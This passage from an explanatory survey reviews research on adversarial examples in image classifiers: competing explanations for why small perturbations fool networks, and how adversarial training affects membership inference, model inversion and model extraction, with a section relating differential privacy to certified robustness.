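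| Dataset and budget | Networks | Compared with the best ordinary network | Compared with the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 |

Comparing with the best ordinary network exaggerates the accuracy lost through adversarial training, because that network may have a better architecture or have trained on far more pictures. It is still the relevant comparison for somebody who could use either network. Comparing networks with the same architecture better isolates the effect of training, but it covers only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 networks and 41 of the 98 in the first row. It may also understate the loss for recent networks that trained on millions of extra pictures, since the ordinary networks trained without them.

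Robust networks now lose less accuracy on ordinary pictures than they used to. On ImageNet, the robust networks of 2019 averaged 62.56% accuracy on ordinary pictures, and those of 2024 averaged 77.35%. On CIFAR-10, the top robust network reaches 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary network and means 6.4 errors per 100 pictures instead of 0.5. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the smallest gap at the L∞ budget, at 4.27 points.

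## 2014 to 2026: explanations of why small perturbations work

Researchers still disagree about why such small changes fool a network. If the weakness comes from the training data, an attacker can find it using another network trained on similar pictures, but if it comes from chance details of one network, the attacker needs access to that network.

### Local linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small perturbations work because networks behave roughly linearly, so thousands of tiny input changes can add up to a large change in the score. They proposed that this also explains transfer, where a perturbation made for one network fools another. If networks trained on similar data all behave roughly like linear classifiers with similar weights, a perturbation aligned with one network's weights is also aligned with the others'.

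The sum of small changes across pixels doesn't explain the weakness by itself. A linear classifier can tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones by averaging 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing every value by 8/255 moves the average by only 0.03, while the averages of the two classes differ by almost 1, because the difference between the classes also adds up across pixels. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Tanay and Griffin showed that linear classifiers have no adversarial examples for some classes of images. The survey also cites later evidence for the linearity explanation, from a type of network called Dense Associative Memory.

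*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear explanation directly. Many networks are built from units that make them exactly linear within each of many small regions of image space. If the strict form of the linear explanation were right, a picture and its fast gradient sign version would lie in the same region. In the test, they lay in different regions, and a line from the original towards the altered picture crossed more regions than a line in a random direction.

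This rules out the strict form, but a looser form is still possible because a function can pass through many regions while its slope barely changes. The success of one-step attacks suggests that the slope is often stable enough for an attack to rely on, though the greater success of iterative attacks shows that it changes enough to affect the results. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) ran controlled experiments and named linearity as one of three major causes, along with the geometry of the categories and the requirement that confidence scores add up to one.

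### High-dimensional geometry

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018), by Gilmer and colleagues, attributes the success of small perturbations to the geometry of high-dimensional data. Its data are points on two spheres with the same centre, and the classifier must identify which sphere each point is on. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives the radii as 1.0 and 1.3. A classifier that measured each point's distance from the centre would make no mistakes. Neural networks trained on the spheres misclassify very few points, but almost every point is close to a misclassified one.

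Gilmer and colleagues proved that this must happen whatever the model. Suppose a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong. The arrangement that keeps these errors as far as possible from the other points is a single round cap. In d dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on this sphere is typically only about 1/√d in size, so most points lie just below the edge of even a very small cap. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

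Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d,

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. With 3,072 dimensions, an error rate of 0.1% puts the average point within 0.056 of an error. At one error in a million the distance is still only 0.086, although two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

If real pictures behaved like this, a network could gain robustness beyond the bound only by making fewer ordinary errors. But ordinary networks are far from such a bound. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' robust network makes slightly more errors on unaltered pictures than RobustBench's ordinary network yet is far more robust, so the ordinary network's error rate can't be what keeps it from being robust. Gilmer and colleagues themselves found room for more robustness on MNIST at existing error rates.

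A robust classifier is possible even on the spheres. Two points on the outer sphere are typically 1.84 apart, while a point on the outer sphere and one on the inner sphere are typically only 1.64 apart, so a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example fails on the outer sphere. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) links every pair of points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above 1.41. This joins the inner points into one large group and leaves the outer points isolated, which is enough to build a robust classifier. Standard networks are extremely hard to make robust on the same data when the dimension is large, so robustness depends on the learning method as well as the geometry.

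### Useful features that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that a network is vulnerable because it has learned something true about the data. They define a feature f as any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, coded y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is

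- useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive
- robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation of each picture
- useful but non-robust if it is useful and an attacker can make that average negative.

Training for accuracy favors any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not it is robust. For example, a picture with label y, either +1 or −1, might have two measurements with independent noise. The first, x₁, averages y with a standard deviation of 1, and the second, x₂, averages 0.1y with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, so its score is x₁ + 40x₂, and the sign of the score gives the predicted label. It is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a classifier that uses only x₁. But a typical picture of class +1, at (1, 0.1), has a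 score of 5, and lowering x₂ by 0.125 brings that score to zero. If the classifier used only x₁, bringing its score to zero would take a change of 1.

To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set so that it contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained (robust) network. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same activations as the training picture in the robust network's second-to-last layer. They gave the altered picture the training picture's label, then trained a new network on the altered pictures in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated this with the features of an ordinary network. The table shows accuracy on the original test pictures.

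| Training | No attack | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced much of the robustness that usually requires adversarial training, at least at the smaller perturbation budget. The weakness to small perturbations therefore depends partly on the data.

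### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

The other experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify new pictures:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training picture. In one version the choice is random. In the other, each class always becomes the next one on the list, so every cat becomes a "deer".
3. Perturb the picture with projected gradient descent, within an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, so that the network gives it the chosen class.
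4. Label the perturbed picture with that class. To a person, the picture looks unchanged and the label looks wrong.
5. Train a new network on these pictures only, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The researchers also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "fish".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
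|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class version gives lower accuracies but stronger evidence. In that training set, every image that a person would recognise as a cat is labelled "deer". A network that learned only from visible shapes would classify clean images of cats as "deer" and score close to zero. The correct answers must therefore come from something in the perturbations that also occurs in real pictures of the class.

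If such features belong to the data, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that alters them should fool all of these networks. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to perturb images toward the next class, labelled them as that class, and trained five architectures on them. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations. This supports the explanation, though it is a correlation across only five architectures.

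### The published replies

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations also contained faint versions of robust features. With random labels, the visible content has no relation to the label, so a network can learn from even a slight push towards the chosen class. Goh trained a linear classifier using only ten features he could prove were robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label set, but only 6.81% after training on the next-class set, which is below the 10% expected from guessing. Leakage therefore explains some of the random-label result, but Goh found no evidence of it in the next-class version.

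*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled pictures even without perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, had it label the training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures and wrong labels reached 49.7%. Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the network that produced them. In a more extreme case, he had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing. A second network trained on those labels recognised 91.04% of handwritten digits, although it had never seen a digit during training. Training a second network on the first one's labels in this way is a kind of model extraction.

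In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that information passes from the first network to the new one, but pointed out that this happens between different architectures, so the information can't be a copy of the weights. In their view, the information consists of features, which must be useful on clean pictures for the new network to work on them.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made perturbations that contain no such features. He trained one target network and ten others on CIFAR-10. At each step, his attack moved the picture in the direction

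−( ∂J/∂x for the target and the wrong label + the average of ∂J/∂x for the ten others and the correct label ),

so that the target made a mistake while the others stayed correct. The table shows the results for an L∞ budget of 8/255. The transfer column gives success on another newly trained network, and the last two columns give the accuracy of a network trained on next-class pictures.

| Perturbation | Fools the target | Transfers | Correct label on clean pictures | Next-class label on clean pictures |
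|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned the visible content and called clean cats "deer". It learned from both the visible content and the perturbations when the perturbations were ordinary, though the visible content had more influence in this replication. How much a network learns from the perturbations therefore depends on the details of the experiment.

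Nakkiran also built a dataset of nearly black and nearly white pictures, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. A deep network was robust after one pass over the data. After it was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 made it fail on almost every test picture. Overfitting can therefore make a network vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile features.

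Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that correcting other flaws in a network therefore won't remove the problem. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, since the perturbations that didn't transfer were the ones from which a new network couldn't learn.

### How much of image space a class fills

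Salvatore and colleagues returned to geometry in March 2026, but measured the networks rather than the data. They define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all images that a network assigns to that class with confidence above 0.9. They sample from this set much as in face inversion, by following the input gradient from a starting image until the confidence exceeds 0.9. Each starting image is random noise, with pixel values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

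They then measure in how many directions the samples vary. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along the perpendicular directions that best describe the samples. The participation ratio is

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ².

The participation ratio is 3 for three equal variances, but 100/66, or about 1.5, for variances of 8, 1 and 1, because most of the variation is in one direction. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural pictures of one class. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural pictures. The researchers argue that a set extending in almost every direction fills so much of image space that any picture is close to it, whatever the picture shows.

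The figure of 3,060 is close to the participation ratio of a million samples of pure noise, which would be about 3,063. The procedure stops altering the noise as soon as the network is confident, so if a slight change is enough, the samples remain almost pure noise. The figure therefore doesn't independently measure the shape of the whole set, but the result does show that slightly altering noise can make an ordinary network confident of any class. A different estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural pictures, though it uses the same samples.

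The link from dimension to distance is proved only in a toy model. It replaces the class with a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D dimensions, placed at random. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. Each dimension in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6. For D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all the dimensions. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, four times the longest perturbation that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows. The model shows that distance falls as dimension rises, but not that it falls far enough to explain imperceptible changes.

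For real networks the evidence is a correlation. Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional samples and a greater distance between random noise and the nearest image the search could find. The most robust still had a participation ratio, a measure of dimension, of about 250. Some samples for their lowest-dimensional classes were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, but nearly all the others looked like noise. No network was trained to reduce this dimension, so adversarial training may produce both the lower dimension and the robustness without one causing the other. The sampling method may also explain part of the relation between dimension and distance, because the samples start as noise. A stronger test would reduce the dimension directly and measure whether robustness rises.

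### Comparing robust networks with people

If networks rely on features that people don't use, making the networks robust might make them see more as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence for this from several experiments, in which images optimised to control an adversarially trained network also affected people's responses. The paper also mentions a suggestion that each person may have individual weaknesses like those of a network. These would be hard to find, because an experimenter can't optimise an image against one person's vision as an attacker can against a network.

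Their own experiment used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. For each pair of networks, they searched an image generator's inputs to find pictures that the two networks confidently assigned to different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

People agreed with the networks 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so a network that categorised pictures as people do would have matched them about 86% of the time. The average for the networks had to be near 50%, because the two networks always disagreed and every choice matched exactly one of them, so the informative result is that no network did much better than the others.

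Seventeen other robust networks, not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between two people. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often. The pictures were not small perturbations of photographs, so the result doesn't show that the networks fail within their perturbation budgets. Adversarial training keeps the label stable close to each training picture, but the decision boundary elsewhere can still be very different from a person's.

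### Shared features and particular training sets

If ordinary perturbations mostly exploit features that many networks learn from the same kind of data, an attacker trying to manipulate a classifier's output benefits most from knowing the data distribution. A surrogate trained on different pictures of the same kind would learn many of those features. Membership inference instead depends on how a model differs from others trained on similar data without the record in question. The likelihood-ratio attack uses shadow models to remove what all such models have in common. This contrast is an inference from separate lines of research, since none of the experiments on perturbations measured membership.

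An attacker can fool a target model without querying it, by using a perturbation made on another model that transfers to the target. However, the attacker cannot tell from similar data alone whether a particular record was in the target's training set, because two training sets could both resemble that data and differ only in that record. To find out, the attacker needs some output of the target, its weights or another source of information.

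The limits of transfer show where the contrast is too simple. Targeted perturbations often fail on a different architecture, so networks don't share all the features that an attacker can exploit. Nakkiran's perturbations fooled one network and almost no others, and finding them required that network's gradients. His networks had the same architecture and training pictures, and differed in their random starting weights. His attack therefore exploited something peculiar to one training run, which wouldn't necessarily reveal anything about who was in the training set.

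His black and white pictures are a clearer exception, because both attacks exploit overfitting there. A network that has memorised a white picture labelled "black" has bent its decision boundary around that record, which makes the network easy to fool. The record should also be an easy target for membership inference, because a network that hadn't trained on it would almost certainly answer "white". But if useful non-robust features account for most of the vulnerability to perturbations on real photographs, measures against overfitting should reduce membership inference much more than they reduce that vulnerability.

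## 2019 onwards: how training for robustness changes what a model leaks

Networks trained to resist small perturbations usually reveal more about their training data than ordinary networks do. Song, Shokri and Mittal showed this in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) by running membership inference attacks on networks trained with six defences. Later work suggested that robust networks can also be easier to invert and to copy. It is less clear whether robustness itself causes the leak, and this seems to differ between attacks.

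### Membership inference on six defences

In three of the defences, the designer attacks the network during training. The first is Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. The second, a distributional version, penalises large perturbations instead of forbidding them. The third, a difference-based version, penalises any difference between the network's predictions for a picture and for its perturbed copy.

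In the other three, the designer computes an upper bound on the loss that any perturbation within the budget could cause, and trains the network to lower that bound. Interval bound propagation computes the bound by tracking the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. If a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂ and both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, its value must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The other two methods get their bounds from duality, a technique in optimisation, and abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs.

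Song and colleagues used three datasets: Yale Face, with 1,900 training photographs of 38 people; Fashion-MNIST, with 60,000 small training pictures of clothes; and CIFAR-10. The L∞ budget was 0.1 for the clothes and 8/255 for the others. The basic test is a single threshold on the network's confidence in the correct label. Two new tests make use of the defence:

- The attacker perturbs the picture with projected gradient descent and applies the threshold to the confidence that remains.
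- If the defence comes with a provable bound, the attacker applies the threshold to the lowest confidence that the bound allows.

Suppose a robust network gives the correct label a confidence of 0.98 for a training picture and 0.95 for a new one. If a perturbation lowers these to 0.90 and 0.30, the attacker can tell much more easily which picture was in the training set.

The table gives the accuracy of the most successful of these tests, in per cent. Half the candidates were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The provable defences did not scale to the large CIFAR-10 network.

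| Training | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9 | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| Adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | 68.8 | 64.5 | 75.7 |
| Distributional | 64.1 | 59.5 | 67.2 |
| Difference-based | 65.6 | 58.8 | 67.1 |
| Provable, duality | 64.5 | 50.6 | – |
| Provable, abstract interpretation | 67.1 | 50.8 | – |
| Provable, interval bounds | 76.1 | 52.7 | – |

Song and colleagues also report the attacker's advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, or twice the amount by which accuracy exceeds 50%. On Yale Face, the largest advantage against a robust network was 4.5 times the advantage against the ordinary one. The ratio was 2 on Fashion-MNIST and 3.5 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training also roughly doubled the advantage on a dataset of smartphone sensor readings, so the effect isn't limited to images.

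The attacker doesn't need to know the exact perturbation budget used in training. Against face networks trained with a budget of 8/255, the attack worked best with perturbations of 9/255 or 10/255. An attacker can learn more by perturbing a CIFAR-10 picture towards each of the nine wrong labels, because the results show how far the picture is from each boundary. A small neural network trained on those results distinguished cat pictures in the training set from those outside it with 90.6% accuracy.

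These figures are averages. Song and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on the target model's own members and non-members, and they did not report true-positive rates at very low false-positive rates.

### The gap between training and test pictures

Because adversarial training keeps the prediction constant around each training picture, each picture has more influence on the decision boundary. Song and colleagues tested this on 60 CIFAR-10 training pictures, removing ten at a time and retraining. Removing a picture changed the robust network's confidence on that picture more than it changed the ordinary network's.

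Robust training keeps a network's labels stable under small perturbations, but this stability carries over poorly to new pictures. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network labels 100% of training pictures and 95% of test pictures correctly, while the robust one labels 99% and 87% correctly. When projected gradient descent is used to perturb the pictures, the robust network still labels 96% of training pictures correctly but only 47% of test pictures. Test pictures that a perturbation can push across the decision boundary also tend to have a high loss before they are perturbed, so even the basic membership inference test, which uses unperturbed pictures, works better on the robust network.

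Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms*, turned this gap into an exact result. Their attacker tries to perturb a picture and guesses "member" if the label survives. The true-positive rate is then the robust accuracy on training pictures, and the false-positive rate is the robust accuracy on new ones. If the perturbation attack always finds a mistake where one exists, then

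advantage = robust accuracy on training pictures − robust accuracy on new pictures.

Song and colleagues measured 96.1% and 46.6%, which gives the attacker an advantage of 49.5 percentage points and a correct guess about 74.7% of the time. Their best confidence test was right slightly more often, at 75.7%. An attacker who instead checked whether the network labelled the unperturbed picture correctly would be right about 56.4% of the time.

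Yeom and colleagues got better results by measuring how far a picture is from the decision boundary. The attacker estimates this distance in three norms and uses one shadow model to learn which distances are typical of members. The attack's accuracy reached 90% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of photographs of well-known people. This was a small and easy case, with only 1,560 photographs of 12 people and each network trained on a quarter of them. On CIFAR-100, checking whether a perturbation changed the label was no better than checking the original label, and sometimes worse, because the network had not become robust even on its training pictures.

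### Robust networks that leak less

In Song and colleagues' results on Fashion-MNIST, the most robust networks did not leak the most membership information, which is evidence against robustness itself causing the leak. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack.

| Training | Ordinary test accuracy | Robust accuracy, training | Robust accuracy, test | Best membership test |
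|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 57.1% |
| Adversarial | 90.9% | 96.9% | 68.1% | 64.5% |
| Adversarial, regularised | 87.0% | 81.6% | 78.7% | 51.5% |
| Provable, interval bounds | 86.3% | 82.6% | 78.4% | 52.7% |

An extra training penalty kept the regularised network's raw scores for ordinary and perturbed pictures similar. This network and the interval-bound network were about ten percentage points more robust on test pictures than the adversarially trained network, yet leaked less than the ordinary network. They also fitted their training pictures less closely. On this dataset, the three provable defences reduced the membership risk, although Song and colleagues wrote that all six defences increase it.

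They attributed the exception to poor fit, and tested this by training a network with a provable defence on only 20% of CIFAR-10, which it could fit well. The membership test was correct up to 78.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for an ordinary network trained on the same number of pictures. With larger perturbation budgets, the network fitted the pictures less well and the leak shrank again.

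In another experiment, the researchers varied how many CIFAR-10 training pictures they perturbed. When they perturbed all of them instead of half, robust accuracy on test pictures rose only from 43.2% to 46.6%, but on training pictures it rose from 75.9% to 96.1%. The best membership test improved from 67.2% to 75.7%. The leak therefore seems to come from robustness that the network has only on its training pictures, which is a form of overfitting.

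Regularisation helped less on Yale Face. It raised robust test accuracy from 77.6% to 88.5% and lowered the membership test's accuracy from 68.8% to 63.1%, still well above the 55.9% for the ordinary network. On Fashion-MNIST, the regularised network lost about five points of ordinary accuracy. Yeom and colleagues suggest larger training sets as another defence, because robustness needs more data to generalise. These experiments predate robust networks trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic pictures, which could leak less about each real picture.

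### Recognisable gradients

The explanation is different for model inversion, because the attacker follows the input gradient to produce a picture that a person can recognise. In the earlier example, the classifier's most accurate score is x₁ + 40x₂, and a small change can reverse x₂, the more informative measurement. The input gradient of this score points almost entirely along x₂. A perturbation within an L∞ budget of 0.125 can remove more than x₂ contributes, so adversarial training gives x₂ no weight, and the gradient then points along x₁. If x₁ were a visible feature, such as the outline of a nose, an inversion attack on the adversarially trained model would draw that outline.

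In *Robust or Private?* (2019), Mejia, Gamble and colleagues compared two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with an adversarially trained one. They started from a plain grey image and repeatedly changed it to raise the raw score of a chosen class. With "bird" as the target, an ordinary network labelled the image a bird after 3 steps, while the robust network took 1,136. The ordinary network needed fewer steps because almost any image has an adversarial example nearby. Its image had fractal patterns and little that looked like a bird, whereas the robust network's reconstruction showed a recognisable bird.

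The researchers also tried to get better pictures from the ordinary networks. Working from coarse to fine detail helped, but the pictures were still less clear than the robust network's. A generative network, which learns to produce realistic pictures, mostly copied the look of its training pictures and added a little noise to fool the classifier.

Mejia and colleagues then measured the L2 distance from each reconstruction to the closest training picture. It averaged 82.4 for the robust network and 97.1 and 132.5 for the ordinary ones. But they acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish copying a particular picture from capturing what a class has in common. The backgrounds suggest that the reconstructions captured common features, since boats appeared on water, while dogs, whose backgrounds vary, appeared against plain contrasting colours. The robust network had also overfitted more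 than the ordinary ones, with 99.7% accuracy on training pictures and 78.5% on others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robustness.

Researchers interested in the images themselves also used this property. Engstrom and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, 2019) recovered recognisable images from a robust network's internal activations, and Santurkar and colleagues (*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, 2019) used a robust classifier's gradients to generate and edit images.

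### Faces, features and the choice of judge

Modern inversion attacks search for faces using a generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic face. The attacker, who has the target classifier's weights, changes z until the target assigns G(z) to the chosen person. A separate classifier then checks whether the face shows that person. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, by Torp, Smith and Breuer, uses this method to test whether memorisation or robustness explains the leak.

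One experiment trained a network on photographs with random labels. The network memorised 99.6% of them, but the inversion attack could not reconstruct the faces. This shows that memorising pictures isn't enough for inversion to work. The test is a little unfair, though, because each random class mixes many people and has no single face to recover. A membership inference attack would probably do very well against the same network.

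Another experiment reversed adversarial training, rewarding the network for relying on non-robust features. The share of reconstructions that the judge recognised fell from 84% to 6.5%. This is better evidence that the kind of feature matters, because the researchers changed it directly. The length of training also matters, since stopping ordinary training early lowered the rate from 88.1% to 63.4%, while test accuracy fell from 95.8% to 91.7%.

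If non-robust features protect the faces in a model's training data, adversarial training should make those faces easier to reconstruct. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* and found that the answer depends on how the reconstructions are evaluated. The table shows results for FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. Both evaluations used the same reconstructions. The last column gives the distance between a reconstruction and the person's real photographs, measured with the face recognition network FaceNet.

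| Training | Recognised by ordinary judge | Recognised by robust judge | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.81 |
| Adversarial, smaller budget | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.76 |
| Adversarial, larger budget | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.85 |
| Reversed adversarial | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.23 |

Adversarial training appears to protect faces when an ordinary classifier evaluates the reconstructions, but to expose them when a robust classifier does. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluation as definitive. They suspect that the ordinary classifier misses visible facial structure, and their images of the robust networks' gradients do show the outlines of eyes, noses and mouths. But a robust classifier may also give higher scores to reconstructions from robust networks because it shares their features, just as perturbations transfer between similar networks. The distances, which are computed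 with a separate network, are not consistently lower for either ordinary or adversarial training. A test with human viewers, as in the first face inversion experiments, would be more convincing.

*Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023) suggests that adversarial training may increase leakage as the budget grows.

Smith and colleagues also found that many privacy defences had only obstructed the standard attack. When they changed the attacker's loss and raised the step size tenfold, the share of faces that the ordinary judge recognised rose from 10.5% to 69.2% against one defence. Obfuscated gradients had similarly made defences against perturbations look strong. With the improved attacks and the robust judge, a formula based on ordinary and robust accuracy also more closely predicted the leakage of defences it had not been fitted to. Its pseudo-R², a measure of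 fit on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.60 to 0.74. The two papers come from the same laboratory and cover only face recognition, so it is not yet clear how general this relation is.

### Copying a robust network

Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, asked whether robust networks are also easier to copy. Their attacker doesn't know the target's architecture or training data. The attacker submits unrelated pictures, records the target's confidence scores, and trains a copy to reproduce them. For targets trained to recognize house numbers in street photographs, the attacker submitted ordinary ImageNet pictures. The table gives the copies' accuracy on house numbers.

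| Target | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.2% | 71.7% | 84.3% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.05 | 63.1% | 75.2% | 86.8% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.10 | 65.4% | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.15 | 62.8% | 74.8% | 84.8% |

Copies of robust networks were more accurate than copies of ordinary networks, but most of the difference disappeared as the number of queries grew. Across all their experiments, Khaled and colleagues report that copies of robust networks were up to 1.2 times as accurate. The copies also inherited some resistance to perturbations.

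For adversarial training, they generated a set of perturbed pictures in advance, added it to the training set and retrained, whereas the standard method computes new perturbations throughout training. Their robust targets gained slightly in ordinary accuracy, which is rare for adversarial training. The extra pictures may have acted mainly as additional training data, so the result doesn't establish that networks trained with the standard method are easier to copy.

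### Pixels as private records

When a designer trains a network with differential privacy, the privacy budget ε and the allowance δ directly limit membership inference. An attacker who guesses whether a particular record was in the training set must have

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula gives no useful limit at that false-positive rate. Private training usually caps the length of each record's parameter gradient and adds random noise to the sum of the capped gradients.

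*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer et al., 2019) applied differential privacy to a single picture. Its method, PixelDP, treats the picture as a database and its pixels as the records. The attacker changes the picture by a perturbation r of at most a chosen length L, rather than changing one training record. PixelDP adds noise to the picture, or to an early layer of the network, to make the confidence scores differentially private with respect to this perturbation.

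Write Eₖ(x) for the average confidence in class k over many draws of the noise. Confidence scores lie between 0 and 1, so the privacy guarantee carries over to their averages:

Eₖ(x) ≤ e^ε Eₖ(x + r) + δ,

and the same holds with x and x + r exchanged. If k is the predicted class, the perturbation can lower its average to no less than e^(−ε)(Eₖ(x) − δ), and can raise the average of another class i to no more than e^ε Eᵢ(x) + δ. The predicted label therefore cannot change if, for every other class i,

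Eₖ(x) > e^(2ε) Eᵢ(x) + (1 + e^ε)δ.

When ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, averages of 0.80 for "cat" and 0.15 for the next class give a right-hand side of about 0.43. This is below 0.80, so no perturbation of length L can change the label. Averages of 0.50 and 0.30 give a right-hand side of about 0.84, which is above 0.50, so there is no guarantee.

The guarantee needs a lot of noise. For Gaussian noise on the pixels, the standard formula requires a standard deviation of L√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which is about 0.62 for L = 0.1, more than half the range of a pixel value. Randomised smoothing later gave a much better guarantee for the same noise. If 80% of the noisy copies get the label "cat", the new guarantee covers perturbations up to a length of about 0.52.

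PixelDP's noise limits how much a pixel of the submitted picture can affect the prediction. It doesn't limit how much a training picture can affect the weights, so PixelDP's guarantee doesn't protect the training data. The proof holds for any fixed weights, even those of a network that has memorised every training picture. Song and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that Lecuyer and colleagues had trained with PixelDP. Membership inference was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 55.9% for an ordinary network.

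Private training doesn't guarantee robustness either. A procedure that ignored its training set and always output the same weights would be perfectly private, with ε = 0, but a tiny perturbation might still fool the resulting classifier. The privacy guarantee also applies to single records. The Yale Face training set in Song and colleagues' experiments has 50 photographs of each person, so a guarantee of ε = 1 for one photograph weakens to ε = 50 for all the photographs of one person.

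### Are privately trained networks more robust?

The definitions don't settle how robust privately trained networks are, so researchers have tested them with attacks. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning* (Boenisch et al., 2021) found them less robust than ordinary networks. It also found that badly chosen settings for private training can mask the input gradient, which makes a network look more robust than it is.

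Zhang and Bu (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion, that privately trained networks can be robust if the designer chooses the training settings well, including the cap on each record's gradient. This is compatible with the result of Boenisch and colleagues, who also found that the settings matter. A single comparison between a private and an ordinary network is therefore weak evidence about private training in general.

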